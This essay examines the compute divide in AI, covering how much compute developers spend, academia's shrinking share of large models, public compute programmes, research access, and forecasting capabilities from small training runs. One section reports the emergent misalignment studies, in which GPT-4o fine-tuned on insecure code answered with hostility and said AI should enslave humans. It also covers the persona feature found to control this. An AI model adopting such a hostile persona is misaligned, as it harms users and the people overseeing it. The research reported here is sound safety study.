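# Unequal access to computing power and who can foresee AI risks

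## What computing power has to do with foresight

In artificial intelligence (AI), *compute* means the computing power used to train, run and test models. Developers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP), hours on a specialised chip, or money. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have access to far more compute than everyone else, especially universities. This gap is called the *compute divide*.

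Unequal access to computing power matters for safety because those with more of it may also learn about risks earlier. A company that trains a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, can discover that the model writes working attacks on computer networks while regulators and academics can still study only its predecessor. On one view, this leaves the people who must prepare for a danger dependent on the companies that profit from the product. On the opposing view, any such lead is short and matters little because companies sell access to their models, researchers publish, and competitors copy what works.

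### What developers use compute for

Compute has four main uses: final training runs, experiments, serving users, and testing. A final training run produces the model that a company then names and releases. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 occupied between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, price such runs with a simple equation:

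cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2 an hour.

Developers spend far more on compute for experiments than for final training runs. Before the final run, they train models at various scales to compare designs, generate synthetic data, and train some models that they never release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and Denain and Wu attribute only 9.6% of it to the final runs of released models. At two much smaller Chinese developers that went public in January 2026, they found that the share was 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). OpenAI's totals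 are partly projected, because they come from documents that the company shared with investors in September 2024, before the last quarter. The percentages also measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

Laboratories spend so much on experiments because experiments show which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. Under that equation, ten times the compute with the same staff yields about 2.8 times the progress. A laboratory with equal staff and a thousandth of the compute would move at under 5% of the pace. The exponents are a modelling choice, and the second result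 extrapolates a long way, but it is hard to dispute that researchers need to test an idea to learn whether it was right.

Inference means running a finished model to respond to users' requests. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on it in 2024. In 2025, the company split its compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The outlet estimates that at most 27% of this went to inference for users and at least 66% to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

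Testing what a model can do uses the same chips as serving customers. A tester has the model attempt a set of tasks, often many times over, and every attempt uses chip-hours. The breakdowns for OpenAI, MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic do not list testing separately, so an outsider cannot tell from them how much each company spends on it. Testers also have to compete for compute. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource for all workloads and says customer demand exceeds what it can supply. Demis Hassabis, who led Google's AI laboratory until August 2026, expressed frustration at how little compute went to long-term research, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. A team can therefore be short of compute even when its company has plenty.

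### How large the gap is

Epoch AI converts different chips into H100-equivalents to compare developers. By its median estimates, OpenAI had access to 1.74 million at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), Google DeepMind 1.58 million, and Anthropic 1.19 million. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI's computing power rose about seventeenfold in two years. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023.

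Epoch AI's comparison covers five companies but no universities or national research programmes. What an outsider can rent is a fair starting point for estimating these institutions' access to computing power. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a customer could rent hundreds or low thousands of chips from cloud providers for weeks to months, usually at short notice, for up to tens of millions of dollars. That is enough for a training run of about 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's entire fleet of late 2025 could do two months of work by 1,000 H100s in about fifty minutes, if the company could spread the work perfectly across its chips.

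Renting chips has since become harder. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Cloud providers now ask for multiyear commitments, with upfront payments often as high as 30%. One start-up needed 120 chips for two months and could not find a suitable contract. A university department with a fixed grant is in an even weaker position, and many such departments had already stopped building large models.

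Governments have more money, but they need time to turn it into computing power. Epoch AI roughly estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes half a year, building a data centre that costs about $3 billion takes one to two years, and building one that costs $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years. If a government ordered a facility to match OpenAI's current computing power, and OpenAI kept quadrupling that power each year, the facility would have a sixteenth of OpenAI's computing power when it opened two years later.

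However, the top five AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used 10% to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller language models, and software for images or biology. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the total, and both OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use. The developers' advantage over a university therefore comes from long contracts for large blocks of chips that are managed together. A cloud company could in principle rent such a block to a public body.

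### Two ways in which the gap is hidden

AI companies used to publish how they trained their models, but the largest have mostly stopped. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Stanford HAI also reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers each year on what they make public, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford University's (2025) account of the index lists training compute as one of four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque.

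Outsiders can still estimate training compute, with wide margins. Epoch AI based its estimate for GPT-4.5 on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and on likely start and end dates. Its estimate for GPT-4o ranges from 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and its upper figure for the video model Sora Turbo is a hundred times the lower. In May 2026 Epoch AI noted that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to its compute, data or size. Missing compute figures therefore matter particularly for forecasting, because an outsider who knows only a new model's test scores cannot place the model on the curve.

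Even if companies fully disclosed their final training runs, most of their R&D spending would stay hidden, because most of it pays for experiments. For example, anyone who looked only at final runs would have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* treats GPT-5's final run as smaller than GPT-4.5's, but its total development probably took more compute, since OpenAI's annual R&D compute spending grew from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

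Analysts often have to assume how much computing power goes to training released models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed regulatory thresholds such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. It assumes that 40% of all AI compute in 2025 and 2026 would go to training released models. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply that such training accounted for about 7% of that company's spending. A figure for one company in one year cannot refute a global assumption, but the gap between the two numbers shows how little information outsiders have.

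Some AI companies are starting to disclose more about their compute. MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic all published their compute spending when they prepared to sell shares. In September 2026 Anthropic also released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes compute allocation as one of three measures to publish regularly. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify these measures. Tom's Hardware notes that the company still does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

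### Forecasting, observing and recognising

An organisation can learn of a danger early in three ways, and it may do one without the others. It can *forecast* a capability, which means predicting it before any model has it, for instance by training a series of small models and extending the trend. It can *observe* the capability early, in a model that exists but that few people can use. It can also *recognise* the capability as a risk, which means understanding how what it has forecast or observed could affect people outside the laboratory.

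Suppose a developer's staff watch a new model's score on a programming test climb for several weeks. They have observed a capability, but they may treat it as good news for the product and not ask whether the same skill would help someone break into a hospital's network. A security specialist with no compute might ask that question on the day the score appears. Compute directly helps with forecasting and observing capabilities, but recognizing the risks probably depends more on attention and knowledge of the field where the harm would occur.

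### Four links from compute to power

The argument that unequal access to compute leads to unequal foresight, and then to unequal power, rests on four linked claims. Each could be false even if the others are true, and different episodes test each one.

| Link | Claim | Cases that test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute lets its holder forecast a large model's abilities from small training runs. | Published forecasts from small runs; the forecasting records of insiders and outsiders |
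| 2 | Compute lets its holder have new models first. | Models that companies held before the public knew of them; governments' access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model |
| 3 | Compute, or the money for it, pays for measurement. | University laboratories after large models became too expensive to train; the cost of testing AI agents; the discovery of break-ins by OpenAI's agents in summer 2026 |
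| 4 | Earlier knowledge becomes power. | AI research inside the laboratories; open-weight models and publication |

The outsider's disadvantage is least obvious in forecasting from small training runs, because a rented cluster is enough to train a series of modest models and fit a curve to their results. But the outsider lacks the recipe for the company's next model and a very large run to check the curve against. The company can also be surprised if the curve describes average performance well but a particular dangerous skill doesn't follow the trend.

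A developer has its own model before anyone else almost by definition, but it is unclear how long that lead lasts and what its staff look for in the meantime. Being first gives a company little advantage if it releases the model within days of finishing it, or if a rival reaches the same level in the same month. A company may also use a model for its own work for months without running the test that would reveal a dangerous ability.

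Measurement depends on permission as well as money. Nobody can test an unreleased model if its owner refuses, and a company may invite a tester with a small budget to examine a model that no one else has seen. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents also raise the possibility that the victim of an incident will notice it before the developer does, even though the developer has all the records.

Early knowledge gives its holders power only if they act on it before others catch up. They can use it to improve the next model, win customers, or shape rules while legislators still lack the facts.

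Knowledge gained with large amounts of computing power spreads in several ways. Researchers publish methods that others can reuse. Anyone can download and study the trained parameters of open-weight models, though these models reach a given level of capability some time after closed ones. Companies sell access to released models, so any paying customer can test them from the outside. Journalists and analysts learn from leaks. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's 2024 spending, for example, rest on investor documents that reporters saw. Staff who change employers take what they know with them, as the researcher Noam Shazeer did when he left Google for OpenAI.

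The high cost of experiments may even help companies that follow the leader. Denain and Wu reason that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can repeat the result for a fraction of the price. That competitor should use a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs than the leader does. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of distillation, which in this case means extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude models to train its own. Z.ai, whose share is close to OpenAI's, does not clearly fit. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

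## Universities after large models became too expensive to train

Until 2014, universities produced more notable machine-learning models each year than companies did. Companies have since overtaken them, and Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, attribute much of this change to cost. In 2017 Google spent less than $1,000 to build its first transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In 2023 it used almost $200 million worth of computing power to develop Gemini Ultra, an amount few university departments could afford.

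Universities employ many of the people who can study AI without having a product to sell. Researchers have counted who builds large models, but counting who notices dangers is much harder. People arguing about universities often assume that those who build fewer large models also notice fewer dangers.

### How far universities fell behind

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed count in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. They started from a database of about 650 notable models and kept those that were highly cited, historically important, or the best at some task when they appeared. They left out models that qualified only through wide use, because that criterion favors companies, which have customers. Of the remaining models, they examined the quarter that used the most compute for their time. University laboratories built about 65% of these in the early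 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams built around 81% in 2022.

The imbalance was greatest among large models that learn from raw text or other unlabelled data. In 2022, developers released 23 models with more than a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Sixteen came from industry alone and one from universities alone. The largest such model from an academically led team, ProtT5-XXL, ran on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government facility, but used less than 1% of the compute behind the largest industry model.

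Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson had already described this shift in *Science* in March 2023. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* sets out their argument that industry dominated in computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. Industry's share of the ten biggest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Companies, alone or with universities, had the leading model on 20 standard tests 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. Almost 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

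By 2025 the academic share had shrunk further. For 2023, Klyman and colleagues reported 51 notable models from industry and 15 from universities. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 95, of which 87 came from industry, five from collaborations between industry and universities, two from other bodies, and one from a university alone. These figures cover notable models of every size, so they are not a continuation of Besiroglu and colleagues' series, which covers large models.

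These counts are less independent than they look. Thompson worked on both the *Science* article and the later study, and both used the same database. Stanford HAI takes its figures from Epoch AI, where Besiroglu also worked, and warns that the models are chosen by hand and that older ones are still being added. But the academic share fell so much that a different selection of models would be unlikely to reverse the trend.

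Universities lead industry in AI publications, though not in models. They wrote 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, compared with industry's 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI. Among each year's hundred most-cited papers, the number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, although citations to recent work are still accumulating. Universities may still be producing most of the influential ideas, but companies may also be publishing less of what they know. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, which fits the second explanation.

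### Why they build less, and what they do instead

Even well-funded universities own few advanced chips. Harvard bought 384 H100s in 2023, and in 2024 Princeton announced a purchase of 300 and the University of Texas at Austin a purchase of 600. The same week as Princeton's announcement, Meta said it would buy 350,000. By Epoch AI's method for estimating training costs, 600 H100s would take about 11 weeks to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP and just over two years to complete one of 10^25, if nobody else used them. Individual researchers have far fewer chips. Klyman and colleagues put the typical allowance at one to eight for academics who have any access.

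The gap varied among companies and universities. Besiroglu and colleagues examined the hardware reported in papers for the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Teams with industry members used hardware about five times as powerful, on average, as academic teams did. Around 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics, while some of the others had no more than a university group. A minority of company teams therefore did the most compute-intensive work.

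Cost only partly explains why academics train few large models. Large clusters also need full-time engineers, and a PhD student working alone can't replace them. Some academics avoid large models by choice, since a small improvement to a well-studied system is worth more to a company than to a scientist looking for new ideas. Besiroglu and colleagues looked at about 1.2 million papers in 25 subfields and found that a 10% rise in compute-related words in abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers written by academics alone. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%. This correlation doesn't distinguish academics who couldn't afford large models from those who preferred other topics.

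Many academics who stayed in the field began to study models that companies had trained. Google released the language model BERT in 2018 and let anyone download its parameters. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Academics depended on Google's decision to release the model, but the release let dozens of research teams examine the internals of a system that many of them could not have afforded to train.

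### From building less to noticing less

Besiroglu and colleagues argue that scrutiny will also decline as academics stop building models. In their account, companies share less of their work, so outsiders have less to test. Companies also have less reason to look for faults, because customers and regulators understand the risks poorly and a fast launch brings rewards. Academics can criticise a product without risking their employer's sales. As an example from industry, they cite reports that Google dismissed one of its researchers over a paper on the dangers of large language models.

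The study measured only one step of this argument, the sharing of code. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, its regression implies that an all-academic team had about an 81% chance of publishing its code, compared with about 49% for an all-industry team. The sample is small, and the result only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.035). The study did not count the risks that academics found or missed.

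Companies also have incentives and the means to scrutinize their models well. A developer loses money when its model fails, and it can observe how millions of people use the model, which a university laboratory cannot do. Besiroglu and colleagues accept that these incentives exist but doubt they are strong enough.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson give a more specific reason to expect universities to miss dangers. Some abilities appear only once a model is large, and some harmful traits, such as toxic language, seem to grow with size. A laboratory that can train only small models would not see either until someone let it use a large one. How much universities lose therefore depends on whether a given danger shows up in models they can run themselves, and whether companies let them experiment on larger ones. In a 2018 audit, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found racial and gender bias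 in commercial face recognition without building their own system.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and a small group of colleagues outside the large AI companies reported a risk they had found without training a large model of their own. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving the finished model further training on a small dataset of 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the version published in *Nature*, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time.

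The group had trained the model to do that, but its answers on other subjects surprised them. On a specific set of questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts that when one researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, the model replied that AI should enslave humans and rule the world. Betley's group called the effect *emergent misalignment*. Because they had selected the questions, the 20% figure does not show how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

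Two controls helped narrow down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the results: the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code in an educational setting, where the user had a legitimate reason to want it. Flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change. The group also found the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that anyone can download. Later work has reproduced it elsewhere. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates of about 17% to 35% in four models after harmful fine-tuning.

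OpenAI had GPT-4o before anyone else, could read its internal workings, and could have paid for this experiment many times over. Yet *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, credits Betley's group with the discovery. Someone at the company might have seen the effect earlier and said nothing, but the simplest explanation is that the outsiders ran a cheap test that no one at OpenAI had thought to run.

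The group still depended on OpenAI, which keeps GPT-4o's parameters on its own servers. Outsiders could retrain the model only because OpenAI offered fine-tuning as a service and accepted their data. Without that service, the group could have found the effect in Qwen but could not have shown that it also affected one of the most widely used commercial models. That evidence gives the developer a much stronger reason to respond.

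OpenAI's follow-up in June 2025 shows what a model's owner can add. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and saw the same broad effect. They also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It became misaligned to a similar degree, so safety training neither caused nor prevented the effect. They then rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for wrong responses, and this produced the effect too.

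To look for the mechanism, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. They trained it on activity from GPT-4o and obtained 2.1 million features. They ranked these by how much their activity rose after harmful fine-tuning, tested the top 1,000, and found ten that strongly controlled misaligned behaviour. The most influential one corresponded to what they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. Further training on only 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

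An outsider could not have done this work on GPT-4o, because it requires the model's parameters. Outsiders can do it on open models, and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* describes a similar search for features. In this case, outsiders found the risk despite their lack of compute, but not having access to the parameters limited how far they could explain it.

One discovery is not enough to show that universities miss few dangers. Successes like this become well known, but nobody lists the dangers that outsiders failed to find because an experiment cost too much. GPT-4o had also been public since May 2024, so the case is not evidence of what outsiders could have found while only OpenAI had access. It does refute the strong version of the argument, that people who cannot build frontier models cannot discover what is wrong with them.

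### Public computing power

Besiroglu and colleagues recommend that governments buy computing power for researchers and reserve it for work that companies are likely to neglect, such as safety research and the study of how large models work internally. The main federal programme in the United States is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). It began as a pilot in January 2024 and connects researchers with computing power and data from partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of the National Science Foundation's research infrastructure.

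In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre to coordinate the partners and run a national portal for users. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run the centre, according to Bruch (2026). GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* specifies that the award covers operations, management and coordination but not research or the purchase of infrastructure, so the money will not add chips. At $2 an hour per H100, the full $35 million would keep only about 400 chips running for the five years, roughly as many as Harvard bought in 2023.

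NAIRR's capacity depends on what government agencies and companies contribute. This is awkward for a programme meant to support independent work, because a researcher may have to study a company's models using resources that company donated. NAIRR's legal basis is also incomplete. MeriTalk reported that a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it formally.

State programmes are at an earlier stage. By October 2025, according to Marketplace, California had launched CalCompute to explore building a public cluster for start-ups and non-profit researchers, but it had no computing capacity to offer yet. New York had a similar pilot. Most federal supercomputers are not designed for the latest AI work. Hanna Hajishirzi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Marketplace that new public infrastructure was necessary and that governments would probably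 have to subsidise commercial providers as well.

Other countries have also tried providing public computing power. Britain set up its own AI Research Resource, partly to keep talent and stay competitive. In France, the public computing body GENCI helped support BigScience, an international group of mostly volunteer researchers that built the open language model BLOOM. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that the divide may be narrower in China, where government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence provide funding and compute for large models. In Canada, academic demand for AI chips on the national platform grew 25-fold in about a decade, and by 2023 the platform was meeting only 20% of it.

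None of these programmes comes close to a frontier developer, but much safety research does not require that. A university cluster can fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples. EleutherAI, a non-profit that relies on grants and donated cloud services, built models from scratch to study how to stop a model from giving instructions for biological weapons, a kind of experiment that closed models do not allow. The Allen Institute for AI, another non-profit and a NAIRR partner, released OLMo 3.1 Think 32B. xAI's Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters, but according to Stanford HAI, the OLMo model achieved comparable results on several benchmarks because its developers selected and cleaned their data carefully.

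Public compute is most useful for studying dangers that also appear in smaller or open models. To study abilities that exist only in a company's newest model, researchers still need that company's cooperation, however large the public cluster is.

### Access that a company can withdraw

Companies have begun to give scientists more of their products. In July 2026 OpenAI offered 100,000 scientists free access to ChatGPT, with training and support. R&D World reports that the programme is part of a $250 million commitment to outside research through 2027. OpenAI already offered credits to qualifying projects through a separate Researcher Access Program.

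The new programme could help many people who use AI in their research. OpenAI's examples include diagnosing genetic diseases in children and simulating plasma around black holes. The programme offers much less to someone who wants to study the model itself. ChatGPT provides black-box access, which means that users see only its inputs and outputs. A scientist with a free account could not retrain the model as Betley's group did, or examine its internal features as Wang and colleagues did.

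In the same year, OpenAI began to close the self-serve fine-tuning service that had made the first of those experiments possible. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used the service have been unable to start. Since 2 July, OpenAI has also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to create a new fine-tuning job. Existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models. A new group that wanted to repeat the GPT-4o experiment would already need a special arrangement with the company, however large its grant.

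Besiroglu and colleagues propose structured access, meaning formal agreements that would let outside researchers examine a company's model without receiving a copy. They recommend a common protocol so that each company does not invent its own rules. Open problems include who should qualify and how to stop such schemes from favouring institutions that are already well connected. A protocol would also have to allow fine-tuning and guarantee access for long enough to finish and repeat a study, which credits alone do not do.

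A government can also cut off access to a company's model. In June 2026 scientists lost access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, because of a US government order. Such an order can end a research project that relies on a hosted model, even if the project's funding is secure and the developer wants it to continue. Researchers who have downloaded a model's parameters can keep running it on their own machines, although the models they can download may be less capable.

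## Forecasting capability jumps from small training runs

Forecasters train small models to predict how a large one will perform before it exists, so they depend less on a model's owner than researchers who study a finished model do. A developer that forecasts well knows roughly how good its next model will be before it pays for the training run. When the model comes out, the public may see a sudden jump in capability that the developer's staff predicted months earlier.

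Developers can forecast how well a large model will predict text by using models trained with a thousandth of the compute or less. They have much more trouble forecasting whether it will be able to break into a computer network, which is the more important forecast for safety.

### How a developer builds a forecast

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Its *loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, so a model that predicts text better has a lower loss.

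To forecast the loss of a large model, a developer first settles on a recipe: the design of the model, the training data and the training method. It then uses the recipe to train a *ladder*, a series of small models that each use more compute than the last. Once it has measured their losses, it fits a curve through the points:

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

C is training compute, and the other three numbers come from the fit. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer uses, because no model can predict text perfectly. The exponent b determines how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute increases. The developer then enters the compute of the planned large run to calculate the expected loss.

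Suppose a developer estimates that b is 0.05. A thousandfold increase in compute would then multiply the reducible part of the loss by 1,000^(−0.05), or about 0.71. If b is actually 0.06, the factor is 0.66. Over a tenfold increase, the two factors are 0.89 and 0.87, which the developer could easily confuse if the measurements were noisy. Such an error matters more the further the forecast extends beyond the small training runs.

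The developer also has to decide how to split its compute between model size and training data. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so the same amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two most influential studies of this question contradicted each other. In 2020 OpenAI researchers concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, and as a result developers trained several early language models on too little data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Anyone who knew of this correction, the Chinchilla scaling laws, before DeepMind published it could plan and forecast with a better curve than everyone else.

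### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known published forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A run of GPT-4's size was too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the company wanted training methods that behaved predictably as models grew. Shortly after the run started, it made a highly accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data. It fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and used no partial results from the GPT-4 run.

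OpenAI also forecast something closer to a skill. HumanEval is a test in which a model writes short Python functions, and the pass rate is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted another power law:

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

OpenAI registered its predictions of GPT-4's performance before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one it plotted. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

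The 15 missing problems matter because they show a limit of the method. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so the method works only on problems that every model on the ladder solves at least once. It can predict how quickly an existing skill will improve, but not when a skill that the small models lack will first appear.

Some trends also reverse. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did much better. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline. The published forecasts also don't cover the simulated bar exam, on which GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 in the top 10%.

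Outsiders learned that OpenAI could make such forecasts, but could not make their own for its next model. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method from the report, and the graphs show every other model's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

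### What a ladder costs

The following calculation is illustrative and does not describe any company's actual spending. It assumes a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips. It also assumes that each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak, and rents for $2.50 an hour.

| Run | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small run at 1/10,000 | 5 × 10^22 | about 35,000 | about $90,000 |
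| Top rung at 1/1,000 | 5 × 10^23 | about 350,000 | about $0.9 million |
| Frontier run | 5 × 10^26 | about 350 million | about $870 million |

If each rung uses a tenth of the compute of the one above, the lower rungs together add only about 11% to the top rung's cost. The top rung costs $1.1 million at the less favourable 25% utilisation and the lower price of $2 an hour.

The largest run in the ladder would take about two weeks on a thousand rented H100s, seven weeks on the 300 that Princeton bought, and about five years for an academic with eight. A government agency or a well-funded institute could therefore afford a ladder, while most individual researchers could not.

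These sums assume that the first attempt at each rung works, but developers have to tune *hyperparameters* (settings, such as the learning rate, that they choose by trial and error). Lourie and colleagues, who work at Meta and New York University, measured how much tuning a good forecast needs. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. When they tried four hyperparameter configurations at each size, they found no scaling law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

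Small models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A forecaster can therefore do most of the searching on the smallest and cheapest models, which trained in under an hour on a single chip. Just ten attempts at the largest run in the table would cost nearly $9 million.

Even with tuning, extrapolations become less reliable farther from the data. When the same group fitted several curves to independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther away, because each sample gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss. The group advises researchers to use small models to compare designs and not to trust the extrapolated losses alone.

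An outsider who can afford to rent the computing power still lacks the company's training methodology. OpenAI trained its small models with the same methodology as GPT-4. An outside institute would have to use its own, so its curve would describe a model that the company did not plan to build.

### From loss to abilities

Even someone who could forecast a model's loss perfectly would not know what the model will be able to do. In a task with ten steps, where any mistake causes failure and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finishing is p^10. If p rises steadily from 0.7 to 0.9 and then 0.99 as the model improves, the chance of finishing goes from 3% to 35% to 90%.

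A model that improves gradually on individual steps can seem to go from nearly useless to reliable if a forecaster tracks only finished tasks. If a tester gives the first model 20 attempts, it will more likely than not fail all of them. When p, the chance of success on each of the ten steps, is 0.5, the model finishes about once in a thousand attempts, so the tester would need thousands of attempts to estimate its success rate. OpenAI's use of logarithms makes sense because the logarithm of p^10 is ten times the logarithm of p, so a rise that looks sudden in percentages becomes smooth. The forecaster still has to know which steps to measure and pay for enough attempts.

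Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which are absent in small models and present in large ones. Their examples included three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. They argued that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from small models. If they were right, researchers who train a series of progressively larger small models would still not foresee some of the most important changes.

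In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers measured them. A test that gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit makes gradual improvement look like a sudden rise, as in the ten-step example. Small samples have a similar effect, because a model that rarely succeeds can appear never to succeed.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Partly correct answers to subtraction problems do show that a model is improving, and forecasters should measure them. But a model can get most steps of a task right and still fail, and society feels the consequences when the whole task succeeds. Schaeffer's explanation makes early warning possible in principle, but in practice someone has to choose a finer measure before the jump, and that measure has to track the dangerous task.

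A finer measure does not always help. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied multiple-choice tests, which are simple to score but whose results are hard to forecast. They examined five families of open models on twelve tests and traced each score back to the probabilities it was calculated from.

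To score a model on a multiple-choice question, the tester starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. The tester then considers only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The model gets the point if the correct option has the highest probability.

Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong option 0.08. A larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. The larger model has doubled the probability of the correct option, but it gets the question wrong, while the small model got it right. To predict the score, a forecaster needs to know how the probabilities of both the correct and wrong options change with model size.

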